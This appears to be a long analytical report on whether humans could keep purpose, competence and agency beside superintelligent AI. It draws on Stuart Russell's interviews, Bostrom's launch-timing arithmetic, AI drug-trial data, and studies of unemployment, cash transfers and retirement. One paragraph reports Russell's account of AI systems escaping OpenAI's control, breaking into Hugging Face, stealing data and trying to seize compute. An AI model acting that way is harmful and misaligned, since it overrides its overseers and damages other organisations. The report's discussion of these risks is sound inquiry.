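# Whether humans and superintelligent AI can coexist in a healthy and vigorous civilisation

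## Russell's question and the terms needed to answer it

Most research on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) concerns machines that harm people or take power from them. A separate problem arises if engineers build AI far more capable than any human and it does what they hoped. People would then have to live beside something that outdoes them at almost everything they have trained for, worked at or taken pride in. Whether a civilisation could stay healthy and vigorous under those conditions depends on economics, psychology and politics, and on what makes a life good.

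This report takes the wording of its question from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the field's standard textbook. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, a December 2025 interview for The Times, Whitworth raised the possibility that we create superintelligent AI safely and it cures diseases and ends drudgery. Russell replied that this would still leave the question of whether we can coexist with it "in a healthy, vigorous way" or whether it would "vitiate human civilisation and leave us all purposeless". He thought a golden age was possible, but he could not see how people would reorganise the economy or fill their time, or why they would get out of bed or go to school. He said he keeps asking people to describe how it might work, and nobody can. In The Diary Of CEO's *The Man Who Wrote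 The Book On AI* (2025), a podcast from the same month, he said he had asked hundreds of people, including economists and science fiction writers.

"Leave us all purposeless" describes an extreme outcome. A civilisation could decline badly while many of its members still had something to live for, so showing that some people would keep a purpose does little to answer the question.

Russell had raised this worry before the interview. In 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, recorded soon after his book *Human Compatible* (2019), he grouped humanity's loss of purpose with nuclear war and climate change, calling it "another disaster". In CNN's *The amazing and frightening potential of AI* (2023), he said that people who came to depend on AI might lose "the incentive to learn and to be capable of anything". But he also suggests, in the World Economic Forum's *Stuart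 Russell On Why The Future Of AI Is In Our Hands*, that AI could let people "live wisely and agreeably and well". *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) estimates that if AI raised everyone on Earth to a living standard considered respectable in a rich country, world output would rise from $76 trillion to about $750 trillion a year.

### Survival, control and vigour

Discussions of superintelligence tend to conflate three questions: whether people would survive it, whether they would control it, and, if both went well, whether their civilisation would stay vigorous. The answers can differ. People could survive without control, as a protected species does. They could also survive and keep control, in that the machines always obeyed them, and still find no reason to learn anything.

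Russell's gorilla problem is about control. The human line split from the gorilla line a few million years ago, and gorillas now have no say in whether they continue to exist, because humans are so much more intelligent. *Human Compatible*, as 80,000 Hours quotes it, defines the problem as whether humans can maintain their "supremacy and autonomy" in a world that includes substantially more intelligent machines. Russell worries about a weaker species depending on a stronger one. The gorillas' future depends on human decisions whether or not humans dislike them, and a gorilla in a well-run reserve has no more say than one in a forest that loggers are clearing.

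If people do not control their own civilisation, Russell says in The Independent's *AI pioneer warns UK is failing to protect against ‘existential threat’* (2023), "we have no say in whether we continue to exist". The NZ Herald, reporting another interview with him, linked the gorilla problem to what he calls the King Midas problem, the difficulty of stating an objective that one will not later regret. If designers solve that problem, machines and people are no longer in conflict, and the gorilla problem goes away too. This seems right about survival but less obviously right about autonomy, which the definition also mentions, because a gorilla with a perfectly kind keeper is still under the keeper's control.

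When he is being careful, Russell separates the question of vigour from the other two. In *If We Succeed* he supposes that researchers have overcome every technical obstacle to safe superintelligence, asks "Are we then home free?" and answers "Not necessarily". One of his reasons is that a malicious developer might ignore the safe design. Another is that exertion is tiring, so people might build machines slightly more helpful than is good for them and slide into enfeeblement, his word for losing human capability and autonomy through over-reliance on machines. On The Diary Of A CEO he said that nobody should want anything resembling human-level AI until there are solid answers both on safety and on how societies could flourish alongside it. He would accept a fifty-year pause to find them.

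He has returned to the subject several times since. In February 2026, in Hindustan Times' *AGI will improve life, but it still several major breakthroughs away*, he named "two big questions": how to keep power forever over entities more powerful than ourselves and, if we manage that, what purpose human life has. In November, he said in Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct* that the change would exceed the wheel or electricity "because it breaks the chain of civilisational continuity". He did not explain the phrase, which came just after his argument that it is not clear where people could still deliver economic value once machines do both the physical and the mental work.

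That same month, the interviewer in NDTV's *Can AI Destroy Humanity?* asked Russell whether humans would lose control suddenly or gradually, and he described both a fast route and a slow one. On the slow route, offices, governments and universities hand over one task after another. The people who used to do the thinking get worse at it, become more dependent on the machines, and so hand over more. Russell made the same claim about children in *TI pioneer*, an interview with the Estonian broadcaster ERR, where he said that those who delegate mental work to machines lose ability at a frightening rate. If he is right about the slow route, vigour cannot be left until after control is secure, because a population that had forgotten how to run things could lose control even if the machines never resisted it.

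### What the terms mean

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Russell loses to his phone at chess because the phone is better than he is "in that little world"; a superintelligence would have the same advantage over its user in medicine, law, engineering and conversation. Company heads more often talk about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed human capabilities in every relevant respect. The step from AGI to superintelligence may be short. Russell points out in *If We Succeed* that intelligence does not lie on a single scale (a search engine has excellent memory but cannot plan at all), and that AI that matched people in every respect would almost certainly already be far ahead of them in many.

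An aligned AI reliably acts in the interests of the people its makers intend it to serve. Similarly, a good accountant works for her client's benefit even when the client's instructions are muddled, and asks when she is unsure. Russell's technical proposal is for a machine that also asks. It has no fixed objective. It tries to satisfy human preferences, starts out uncertain what they are, and learns about them from what people say and do. He reports that, under certain assumptions, researchers can prove that such a machine has a value to humans of zero or more, and that its uncertainty gives it no incentive to resist being switched off.

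Russell told 80,000 Hours that human beings do not, in the long run, want to be enfeebled, so a properly designed machine would sometimes refuse to help, much as a parent at some point stops tying a child's shoelaces. But if the word "interests" already covers people's long-run strength, then an aligned AI that serves those interests perfectly preserves human vigour by definition, and the definition alone would settle Russell's question. It is more useful to leave the question open, because an AI might reliably serve people's health, safety and stated wishes for decades before anyone could tell whether its help had left them stronger or weaker.

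Purpose means having aims that give a person reason to act and that the person's own effort advances. Russell mentions hospice volunteers, who keep dying people company and find it deeply rewarding. Because this definition requires that effort advance the aim, a person's longing for a cure for dementia does not count as a purpose if machines will find the cure on the same day whatever she does.

Competence is the knowledge, skill and judgement to pursue one's aims without relying on someone or something else to do the work. A driver who can find the way home across the city when their phone battery dies is competent at navigating.

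Agency is an effective say over one's own life or over the direction of a society. A tenant who can turn down a bad flat has individual agency. A town has collective agency if its vote against a bypass stops it from being built.

Flourishing is the widest of these terms and means a life going well as a whole. A retired teacher, for example, might have fair health, old friends, a garden that needs work and a seat on the school board. Her flourishing may include health, pleasure and relationships as well as purpose, competence and agency, and people disagree about how much each contributes.

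Russell does not define "vigorous" in any of these interviews, though he comes close in the one with 80,000 Hours. He asks there what kind of culture would produce adults who keep their "curiosity and autonomy and vigor", and he describes the failure as a human race that has lost purpose, most of whose members have very little autonomy, awareness, knowledge or learning. This roughly corresponds to purpose, competence and agency, so we can provisionally define a vigorous civilisation as one whose people keep all three across generations. The definition covers generations because the first adults to live with superintelligence would have gone to school before it existed, and their good condition would be little evidence of their grandchildren's.

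### Three tests

The rest of this report uses purpose, competence and agency as tests, examining what happens to each in every piece of evidence and proposed future. Contentment would be easier to measure, but a population could report high contentment while losing all three.

Each of the three needs its own test, because a person can have some of them without the rest. A violin-maker in a one-party state, with a full order book and a happy home, has purpose and competence but no say in how the party runs the country. A citizen of a working democracy may have a vote that counts but no skill beyond ordering things on a phone. Competence does not guarantee purpose either. Russell likes a scene from the television series *Humans* in which a very bright teenager sees no point in studying medicine, because she would need seven years to qualify and a robot needs seven seconds. She could still become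 a good doctor, but she has lost the prospect of her effort making a difference to any patient.

Agency can be individual or collective. A person might arrange her private life exactly as she pleased in a society whose overall direction humans no longer decided. So even a good argument that people could stay busy and cheerful alongside superintelligence may leave most of Russell's question unanswered. But one loss may also lead to another, as on his slow route, where people gradually lose competence and eventually lose control. How strongly the three depend on one another in practice is an empirical question.

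### Why the question has become practical

Russell wrote in *If We Succeed* that the vast majority of AI researchers expected human-level general AI within this century, citing a 2018 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues. The people building the systems now give much earlier dates. At the November 2026 event that Hindustan Times reported, Russell said that almost all the company leaders expect AGI between 2027 and 2030.

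His own view is less clear. In February 2026 he thought AGI was "several major breakthroughs away", and Sinha, in *75 per cent chance Artificial General Intelligence will not succeed*, reports his estimate that the current effort would probably fail for technical reasons. Mint's *AI could hold humanity hostage to survive* reports him saying in November 2026 that the world was one to four years from AGI. He may not have changed his mind, because Hindustan Times, covering the same conversation, attributes that range to the company heads and reports Russell adding that, as an outsider, he does not know where the leading edge is.

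Much of the case for early dates rests on AI that does research, including research on AI. A system good enough at this work could design a better system, which could design a better one still, and capability could quickly rise far above human level. The mathematician I. J. Good described this process in 1965 and called it an intelligence explosion. In December 2025 Russell said that several companies were worried it might start happening. By his account in Mint eleven months later, a single OpenAI system had solved 400 of the 4,000 most important problems in mathematics within days. Success in mathematics does not prove that an intelligence explosion has begun, and forecasts from people who are raising money for AGI deserve some scepticism. But nobody can currently rule out a date as early as 2030, which would make this a problem for today's schoolchildren rather than their descendants.

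Russell's question assumes a safety that does not yet exist. He recounts in NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy* that in July 2026 OpenAI lost control of AI systems, which broke into another company, Hugging Face, stole information and tried to take over OpenAI's own computing infrastructure.

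## Why curing disease differs from preserving purpose

Suppose engineers prevent failures like that one and build a superintelligence that safely cures diseases, as in the question Whitworth put to Russell. Its cures would not show that it could also give people a purpose. A doctor can give health to a patient who does nothing, but a purpose consists partly in what the person does, which nobody else can do for them.

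### Goods that others can give and goods that people must enact

People can receive some goods without doing anything. If the council cleans up the water supply, a resident has clean water whether or not she helped. Other goods consist partly in the person's own activity, so nobody else can fully supply them. An uncle can pay for his nephew's cello and ten years of lessons, but the nephew still has to do the playing. Purpose is a good of this second kind, because it requires aims that the person's own effort advances.

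Aristotle argued in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that happiness, in the sense of a life going well, is an activity and not a condition. Nobody would call a man happy if he had every virtue but slept his whole life. Similarly, the crown at the Olympic Games goes to people who compete, not to the strongest spectator. Aristotle also thought that a good life needs friends, some money and some luck, all of which can come from outside. So on his view, other people can provide some of what a person needs to live well, but he still has to do the activity himself.

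In *States that are essentially by-products* (2016), the online edition of a chapter from his 1983 book *Sour Grapes*, the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster described states that come about only as by-products of actions people take for other reasons. One of his examples is spontaneity, since a person who tries hard to be spontaneous has already failed. Because some of these states are desirable, people keep trying to produce them directly. Elster called this the moral fallacy of by-products, and in an article with the same title as the chapter, he named such attempts "excess of will".

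A sense of purpose seems to be one of these states. A retired man who keeps bees only to have a purpose doesn't yet have much of one, because he would need to care about the bees. But Elster took seriously the objection that people can reach such states indirectly, and the objection has some force here. The man might start for the wrong reason and, two summers later, care about the bees enough to lie awake worrying about mites.

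Even when people cannot produce a state in themselves at will, someone else may be able to produce it in them. Trying to fall asleep keeps people awake, for example, but a sleeping pill still works. A drug that lifts depression may restore a *feeling* of purpose in much the same way. But no drug could supply effort that advances a real aim, so the argument here rests mainly on Aristotle's point about activity. Elster adds a warning that people who set out to give others a purpose can easily spoil it.

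### Four cases

A nurse vaccinates a two-year-old who screams throughout. The child now has protection against measles, having understood nothing and agreed to nothing. Her immune system does some work but she does none, and medicine at its best is often like this. Some treatment does need the patient to act, as anyone who has had to learn to walk again after a stroke knows. But what the stroke patient wants is to walk, and if a drug regrew the damaged tissue overnight she would hardly miss the exercises. (If drugs did the work of training for healthy people as well, that would be a step towards what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls deep redundancy, in which no practical end needs human effort.)

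If a marathon runner collapses at mile twenty and her friends carry her over the line, she has not run a marathon. Her aim was to run the distance herself, so nobody else could achieve it for her. There is some comfort in this, because it means a faster machine threatens her purpose only if she lets it carry her. Cars have been faster than runners for more than a century, and people still run marathons because they want to do the running themselves.

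Parents are in a harder position. They usually want their child to do well and also want to bring the child up themselves, and in ordinary life these wishes rarely conflict. They would conflict if a perfect nurse, always patient and alert, were available. If the nurse raised the child, the child would be well cared for, but the parent would miss something she cared about. If she sent the nurse away, the child would get a worse upbringing so that the parent could have a purpose, which is hard to defend if the difference is large. Perhaps a child needs the love of this particular parent, in which case no nurse could be perfect. That seems right for bedtime stories, but less so for noticing the early signs of meningitis.

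Finally, imagine a medical researcher who has worked for thirty years on motor neurone disease when a machine cures it. She wanted patients to stop dying of it, and they have. We would think less of her if she wished the machine had waited so that she could find the cure herself. Yet her purpose has gone, and no helper, however well-meaning, could have given patients the cure and still left her the task of finding it. Her research was like building a house, which is over once the house stands. Aristotle contrasted building with seeing, which is complete at every moment.

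The distinction holds in all these cases, but it does not imply that superintelligence would take away every purpose, since the runner can still run. The people most at risk of losing their purpose are those who care about a result, especially one that somebody else needs. Much of the work people are proudest of aims at such results.

### What success in medicine would tell us about purpose

The argument that cures are no evidence about purpose has four premises:

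1. Medicine succeeds by bringing about a state of the patient, and anything the patient does is at most a means to that state.
2. Purpose consists partly in the person's own activity.
3. Skill at giving people health is evidence of skill at preserving their purpose only if the same ability serves for both.
4. The same ability does not serve for both.

Premise 1 is true of vaccines, antibiotics and most surgery. It is less clearly true of addiction and depression, where recovery partly consists of doing things again. Premise 2 follows from the definition of purpose. Anyone who means only the feeling of purpose can reject it, but they would then have to count a population lying in bed on the right drug as full of purpose, which is not what Russell was asking about. Premise 3 seems fine to me as a general point about evidence.

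Premise 4 is the weak one, because success in medicine would be some evidence of general skill and good design. A system that could cure Alzheimer's disease would have to understand a great deal about the brain, probably including motivation, and a system that people could trust to run medicine might also know when to hold back. But the researcher lost her purpose because the machine was so good, and she would have lost it sooner to a better one. "No evidence" is therefore too strong, but the evidence is weak, and for people in her position more medical success could mean less purpose.

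Curing an illness can restore a person's purpose. A violinist with arthritis or a father too exhausted by chemotherapy to read to his daughter has lost the means of pursuing an aim that he still has. For nearly all of today's patients, better medicine brings more purpose, because they can still pursue their aims once they recover. But if a translator recovers from a long illness and finds that machines now do all the translating, she has her strength back and still needs something to use it on.

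Teachers and coaches help provide the conditions for other people's purposes, and a superintelligence might do this better than they do. Purpose therefore does not have to come from the person alone. But one of its conditions is that the person's effort makes a difference, and a machine that could do the task better removes that condition unless it holds back or people choose not to use it.

A superintelligent AI could instead invent tasks for people. Suppose an employer wants a clerk to feel needed, so he has her write reports that he then shreds. If she finds out, she will lose her sense of purpose. *States that are essentially by-products* discusses self-defeating attempts like this, including the possibility that a good enough fake might work. Even a perfect fake would fail here, because the clerk would feel she had a purpose while her reports still achieved nothing.

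A third objection is that few people find their purpose in fighting disease, which is true. If AI cured every disease and did nothing else, some researchers, nurses and family carers would have to find new aims, but they would still have plenty to do. Medical AI on its own would be close to a pure gain. The danger is that a superintelligence that could replace medical researchers could presumably also replace engineers, mediators and anyone else whose aim is to achieve a result that other people need.

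In *Optimising for Flourishing*, Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026) build on a standard measure of flourishing that treats physical and mental health as one domain and meaning and purpose as another. They object to any overall score in which gains in one domain hide serious losses elsewhere. For example, a country whose people lived to 120 but had nothing to do could still score well overall.

### How much health AI has delivered

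Curing disease would be valuable even if it did not preserve human purpose. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that powerful AI could help cure most diseases and extend human life. The blog post *Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (2024) quotes the essay and gives his central prediction, that 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine would take 5 to 10 years. Amodei treats human meaning as a separate area from biology and neuroscience, so he does not assume that cures would settle questions of meaning.

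His forecast counts from the arrival of powerful AI, so drug trials from 2026 can neither confirm nor refute it. They do show which parts of medicine AI has already sped up. Ya Libnan's *AI is shrinking drug discovery timelines Big Pharma says* (2026) reports that Novo Nordisk has cut the rounds of designing, making and testing a new molecule from around eight to three, and the length of each round from eight weeks to four. If the rounds run one after another, the total falls from about 64 weeks to 12. Bristol Myers Squibb told the same reporters that one of its drug candidates for sickle cell disease would not exist without its AI systems.

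Testing drugs in people has changed much less. Mint's *This biotech used AI to make a new pain drug* describes how Alex Zhavoronkov, co-chief executive of Insilico Medicine, volunteered for a trial of his firm's pill, in which staff gave him electric shocks and drew his blood 32 times in under a week. Asked about hopes that AI would disrupt such studies, he replied, "In reality, no freaking way." Some start-ups now simulate trials on virtual patients, and KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials* reports that one start-up correctly predicted five of six prominent results. But regulators still approve only about 12% of drug candidates, a rate that has barely changed in decades.

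As of October 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). In March researchers counted 129 AI-enabled candidates at 69 companies, most of them at an early stage. According to Mint, nearly 80% of those that entered phase 1, which mainly tests safety, had passed it, but only around 20% had passed phase 2, which tests whether a drug seems to work. The FDA's usual rates are about 70% and 33%. One reading is that AI is good at designing molecules with suitable properties but has not yet become much better at picking the right biological target.

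I would not rely on that reading. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* reports a phase 2 success rate of 45% for smaller AI-focused firms, against 29% for the industry. The two estimates cover different sets of drugs, and both rest on very little data. In one analysis that IntuitionLabs cites, eight programmes, or 6.8% of the total, had completed phase 2.

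Rentosertib, a treatment for a fatal scarring of the lungs, is one of two drugs that are further along. Insilico used AI both to find its biological target and to design the molecule. Buntz (2025), in *Insilico’s AI-designed rentosertib shows promise in first phase 2a trial results*, reports a study of 71 patients in which lung capacity rose by 98.4 millilitres on the drug and fell by 20.3 millilitres on placebo. The result is encouraging, but the study was small, and Insilico has now started a phase 3 trial.

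The other is zasocitinib, a daily pill for psoriasis. HealthDay's *EADV* (2026) reports that in a head-to-head trial with about 300 patients in each group, zasocitinib completely cleared the skin of 36.5% of patients, compared with 13.9% for an approved rival. The FDA should decide on it in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). It is less clear whether AI deserves the credit. BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* calls the drug AI-designed, but its discoverers combined machine learning with physics-based simulation, and there is no agreement on how much AI must contribute for a drug to count as AI-designed.

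Patients on zasocitinib also improved more on a questionnaire about how much their skin disease affects their lives. This is a modest example of a cure letting people return to things they wanted to do, and they only have to swallow a pill.

The title of Primack and Rychlewski (2026) is their verdict: *AI is not yet driving drug development*. An executive at the drug company Eli Lilly said of the claim that AI can cure all disease, "It would be great for them to cure one". That was a fair summary of the situation in 2026, but it is little evidence of what a superintelligence could do.

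### Whether purpose keeps people alive

If purpose itself protects health, curing disease and preserving purpose are less separate than they have seemed so far. *Association Between Life Purpose and Mortality Among US Adults Older Than 50 Years* (Alimujiang et al., 2019) studied 6,985 people from a long-running national survey. They answered seven questions about purpose in 2006, and the researchers tracked who died over the next few years. After adjustment for other differences, people in the lowest category of purpose died at 2.43 times the rate of those in the highest. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.57 to 3.75, so the true association could be a good deal smaller or larger.

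Shiba and colleagues (2022) followed more than 13,000 people from the same survey for eight years and again found lower mortality among those with more purpose. The link was somewhat stronger in women. An earlier meta-analysis by Cohen, Bavishi and Rozanski (2016) pooled ten studies with about 136,000 participants and found a 17% reduction. Studies divided the purpose scale at different points, so these figures are not directly comparable, but 2.43 is probably towards the high end.

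The association looks real, but it is much harder to say whether purpose causes the longer life. Someone with heart failure may feel tired and aimless for a year before it is diagnosed, and the illness would then explain both the low purpose score and the early death. Money, friendship and depression could also affect both, and researchers can only adjust for what they have measured. A randomised trial would help. Researchers can't assign people a purpose, for the reasons Aristotle and Elster give, but they could assign them to opportunities, such as a volunteering scheme.

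Even if purpose does lengthen life, we could infer little from that about life after superintelligence. Purpose might lengthen life because people with something to live for exercise more and see their doctors, which protects them from heart disease and strokes. If AI had already cured those, losing their purpose might no longer shorten people's lives. A population could then lose its purpose and still live very long, and we couldn't detect the loss from mortality statistics.

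### Hurrying, and what the extra years are worth

If superintelligence would save lives, each year without it means more deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks how much risk would be worth taking to have it sooner. He considers the risk that AI kills everyone, which Russell sets aside in his question, but we can use the same method to weigh a loss of purpose.

Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive now. He compares them to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering dangerous surgery, since about 170,000 people already die every day. Without superintelligence, he assumes, the average person has 40 years left. With it, rejuvenation medicine would keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence kills everyone with probability *x*, it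 raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, so when *x* is below about 97%.

He then lets the quality of life change. Let *m*₀ and *m*₁ be the yearly risk of death before and after superintelligence, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ the worth of a year of life before and after. Launching is better for people now alive if

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀).

The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* cover cases in which life after superintelligence is as good as now, twice as good or ten times as good. A loss of purpose could make life worse than it is now, putting the ratio of *q*₁ to *q*₀ below one. The first two rows below are Bostrom's, and the other three apply his formula to worse futures.

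| Worth of a year afterwards (a year now = 1) | Highest acceptable risk if people then have 1,400 years | Highest acceptable risk if they then have 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.6% | 66.7% |
| 1 | 97.1% | 33.3% |
| 0.8 | 96.4% | 16.7% |
| 0.5 | 94.3% | none |
| 0.1 | 71.4% | none |

If launching offers 1,400 years of life, purpose hardly affects the result, because a life one tenth as good and 35 times as long still has a higher total value. I suspect this is due more to the multiplication than to purpose being unimportant, since many people would refuse to bet their present lives on fourteen centuries they expected to find barely worth having. Bostrom later relaxes the assumption that each extra year counts for as much as the last, and the acceptable risks fall somewhat. If the gain is only 20 years, losing a third of the quality of life eliminates the case for launching.

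In practice, the choice is mostly about when to launch, so Bostrom also lets the risk fall as safety research advances. If it falls by a tenth each year, the best wait in his basic model is about eight months when the risk starts at 20% and 9.4 years when it starts at 50%. He expects safety research to go fastest once there is a finished system to study, so he often favours quick development followed by a pause of months or a few years before full deployment. Old and sick people should generally want an earlier launch than young and healthy ones, since they have less time to wait.

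Bostrom leaves future generations out of his analysis, says that it does not by itself support any particular policy, and lists many ways a pause could backfire. The mathematician Olle Häggström still reads the paper as mostly favouring rushing, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

About 60 million of the world's 8.3 billion people die each year, or 0.7%. If superintelligence ended all death, a year's delay would lose as many lives, on average, as a 0.7% risk of killing everyone. Waiting a year would therefore be worth it only if it cut the risk of killing everyone by more than 0.7 percentage points. At the present death rate, roughly 3 billion people would die during the fifty-year pause that Russell said he would accept. Attributing all these deaths to the pause assumes that superintelligence would immediately prevent every death, including those from car crashes and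 murders, and the slow pace of drug trials gives some reason to doubt that.

Now suppose that, for lack of purpose, a year of life after superintelligence is worth only half as much as a year today. If superintelligence is coming next year anyway, the break-even risk stays at 0.7%, because the people a failed launch would kill would lose the same diminished future as the people who die waiting. If the people killed by a failed launch could otherwise have kept their ordinary lives, the discount would apply only to the 60 million who die waiting. They would then count as 30 million, and the break-even risk would fall to 0.36%.

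Either way, the sum leaves out everyone who was not going to die that year, though they would lose purpose too. Launching a year early replaces one ordinary year with one half as good for all 8.3 billion people, a loss equal to about 4.2 billion ordinary years. If each of the 60 million people saved lives 40 more years at half the worth, they gain the equivalent of 1.2 billion. On these numbers, launching early would be a mistake even if it carried no risk, unless life afterwards was worth at least 78% of life now. If those saved live for 1,400 years instead, their gain far exceeds the loss.

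Bostrom's models also assume that waiting makes superintelligence safer, but that life afterwards is equally good however long people wait. People could use the time to work out how to keep their purposes. By the same arithmetic, a year of that work would offset the year's deaths if it made everyone's life after superintelligence permanently 0.7% better. Many people will reject that trade because it means accepting 60 million deaths for small improvements to billions of lives, and they may be right to. The trade also depends on somebody doing the work. If nobody did it, 60 million people would still die that year, and the survivors would be no better prepared.

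## What happens to people whose work is not needed

If people did use a delay to prepare, they would have to plan for, among other things, a world without jobs. Bostrom calls this shallow redundancy, in which machines do everything an employer would pay a person to do. People would still have to exercise to stay fit and study to learn Portuguese, whereas in deep redundancy they would not need to do either. Hammerton (2024), reviewing Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia*, reports that Bostrom considers the problem of purpose after work "relatively superficial" compared with deep redundancy.

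Few people who have lost a job would call the loss superficial. But they usually lose their wages too, which a society with superintelligence could afford to replace. If everyone received a comfortable share of what the machines produced, whether Bostrom is right would depend on what else a job gives people and whether they could get it elsewhere.

### What a job supplies besides money

By early 1930 the textile mill that employed most of Marienthal, a village near Vienna, had closed. Soon afterwards, Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel asked villagers to account for their days hour by hour, checked club and library records, and timed people walking down the main street. Library loans had fallen by about half in two years, even though people had far more time to read and the library had dropped its borrowing fee. Political organisations had lost members. The men walked slowly, stopped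 often and could hardly say what they had done since breakfast. The women walked faster because they still had households to run.

Marienthal did badly on all three tests of vigour. Its people lost aims to work towards, read less, and withdrew from the politics that gave them some say over their future. One woman said she wanted her factory job back, and not only for the money, because "stuck here alone between one's own four walls, one isn't really alive" (quoted in Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022, *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*).

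Half a century later, Jahoda listed five things a job provides besides income: a structure for the day, regular contact with people outside the family, shared aims, a status that forms part of a person's identity, and activity. She accepted that other institutions provide some of these, but thought that none combines all five with as compelling a reason to take part as earning a living. A choir, for example, offers company and a shared aim, but its singers can miss a rehearsal without losing income.

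Marienthal cannot show that Jahoda was right, because the villagers lost their wages along with their work, and poverty alone might have made them listless. Their benefits were worth a fraction of their old pay, and some villagers had none.

### Work compared with the same amount of cash

To separate the effects of losing work from those of losing income, researchers need to compare people with and without jobs who receive the same money. Hussam and colleagues set up this comparison in Bangladesh, in camps for Rohingya refugees who had fled ethnic cleansing in Myanmar. The refugees could not legally take formal jobs, and 78% of the sample screened positive for depression.

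The experiment covered 745 people in 149 blocks of the camps and lasted eight weeks. The researchers assigned each block at random to one of three groups. Participants in 33 blocks received 50 taka (about $0.60) a week for answering a short survey. In another 33 blocks, they received 450 taka a week for the same survey. In the other 83, they earned an average of 450 taka a week for about three days of work. On each working day they walked round the block four times and recorded on picture sheets what fifteen neighbours were doing, which took about two and a half hours in total.

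The researchers combined measures of depression, stress, life satisfaction, self-worth, sociability, control and stability into one index. Work raised it by 0.21 units compared with the control group. Cash alone raised it by 0.06, which could easily have been chance. Workers were also ten percentage points less likely than the control group to be depressed, reported fewer days of illness, and did better on memory and arithmetic tests. Some of the benefits remained six weeks after the job ended.

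After the eight weeks, the researchers offered the workers one more week of work at various wages. About 70% were willing to do it for no pay. About 55% preferred the unpaid week to receiving 200 taka for answering a brief survey, though 200 taka was roughly the average participant's savings.

So work can be worth a great deal to people apart from the pay. It is less clear why, and the experiment gives only patchy support to Jahoda's list. Some workers, chosen at random, got a calendar with their working days marked on it. This should have helped if they mainly needed structure, but they felt no better than the other workers. Workers had only slightly more conversations than people who got cash, and the extra ones were on their days off. Both groups also recalled spending their time in much the same way. However, workers felt worse the longer it had been since they last worked, so just being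 called an employee was probably not enough.

The clearest difference was in how valuable people thought they were to their families, and it came almost entirely from men. Men ranked themselves higher if they worked and lower if they received only cash, while women ranked themselves higher in both cases. The researchers could not vary most of these factors experimentally, so they do not claim to have found the cause. But if status in the family explains much of the benefit, the men gained by providing for a household in a community that expects men to provide. Men could not have that role in a society without jobs, although in time people might stop expecting it of them.

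The job existed only because the researchers had designed it. They told the workers that aid organisations needed accurate data on how refugees spent their days, and the workers had no reason to doubt this. A government could probably improve people's mood in the same way, but tasks that achieved nothing would not give them a purpose.

### Money for people who can keep their jobs

*Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2020) found little evidence among 3,362 Swedish lottery players for the popular belief that people who come into money stop working, squander it and end up miserable. The study surveyed the players 5 to 22 years after a draw and compared only those whose prizes differed by chance. Each $100,000 won, after tax, raised overall life satisfaction by 0.037 standard deviations, or about 0.07 points on a scale from 0 to 10.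 The gain did not fade with time. The effects on happiness and mental health were smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

These results are reassuring about money, but we can learn little from them about losing work, because most winners kept working. In earlier research on Swedish lottery players, members of the same team found that winners cut back on work only modestly. Few could have afforded to cut back more, because the typical household in the survey could expect about $1.37 million in income over the winner's remaining life, and most of the large prizes were between $100,000 and $800,000.

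A trial in Illinois and Texas tested something closer to a basic income. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, followed 1,000 people on low incomes who received $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions, and 2,000 others who received $50 a month. Participants were between 21 and 40 at the start, and the larger payment raised recipients' household income by about 40%. In a revision from September 2025, the researchers estimate that the larger payment reduced recipients' employment by 3.9 percentage points and their work by one to two hours a week. Recipients' partners cut back by about as much.

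Participants spent the extra time mainly on leisure, and some of it on driving and managing money. Vivalt and colleagues could rule out even small increases in childcare, exercise and self-improvement. But individuals used the time differently. OpenResearch's *Key Findings*, a summary by the organisation behind the trial, describes Nathan, who halved his 50-hour working week to go fishing and fix cars with his four-year-old son. Shawn, who had been working 72 hours a week, took a break and mostly played a game.

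Recipients reported higher well-being in the first year, but by the second year their well-being matched the control group's. They may have got used to the money, or the pandemic may have made it unusually welcome at the start. Their well-being did not fall below the control group's, as it might have if free money were bad for people.

Other American trials have had mixed effects on employment. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, which the American Enterprise Institute published in February 2026, covers 122 pilots with more than 40,000 recipients. In the 30 randomised trials with published employment results, payments raised employment by an average of 0.8 percentage points, but in the four largest they lowered it by 3.2 points. The large trials deserve more weight because many of the small ones lost track of a substantial share of their participants. The effect is still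 small. Most people keep their jobs when given a modest, temporary income, so these trials provide little evidence about life without a job.

### Retirement

Many retirees keep an adequate income, but surveys tend to find that retirees have less purpose than people in work. *What Is the Purpose in Retiring?* (Best and Hill, 2020) found this among 558 people in Hawaii with an average age of 60, although those who had partly retired reported as much purpose as those still working.

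Such comparisons can mislead because people often retire when something has gone wrong. A bad back, for example, may cause a roofer both to give up work and to lose his sense of purpose. Yemiscigil, Powdthavee and Whillans (2021) tried to avoid this problem in *The Effects of Retirement on Sense of Purpose in Life*, using data on 8,113 Americans. The US pension system gives people a financial reason to retire at particular ages, whatever their health. The researchers used these incentives to estimate the effect of retirement itself, and found that it raised people's sense of purpose by a sizable amount.

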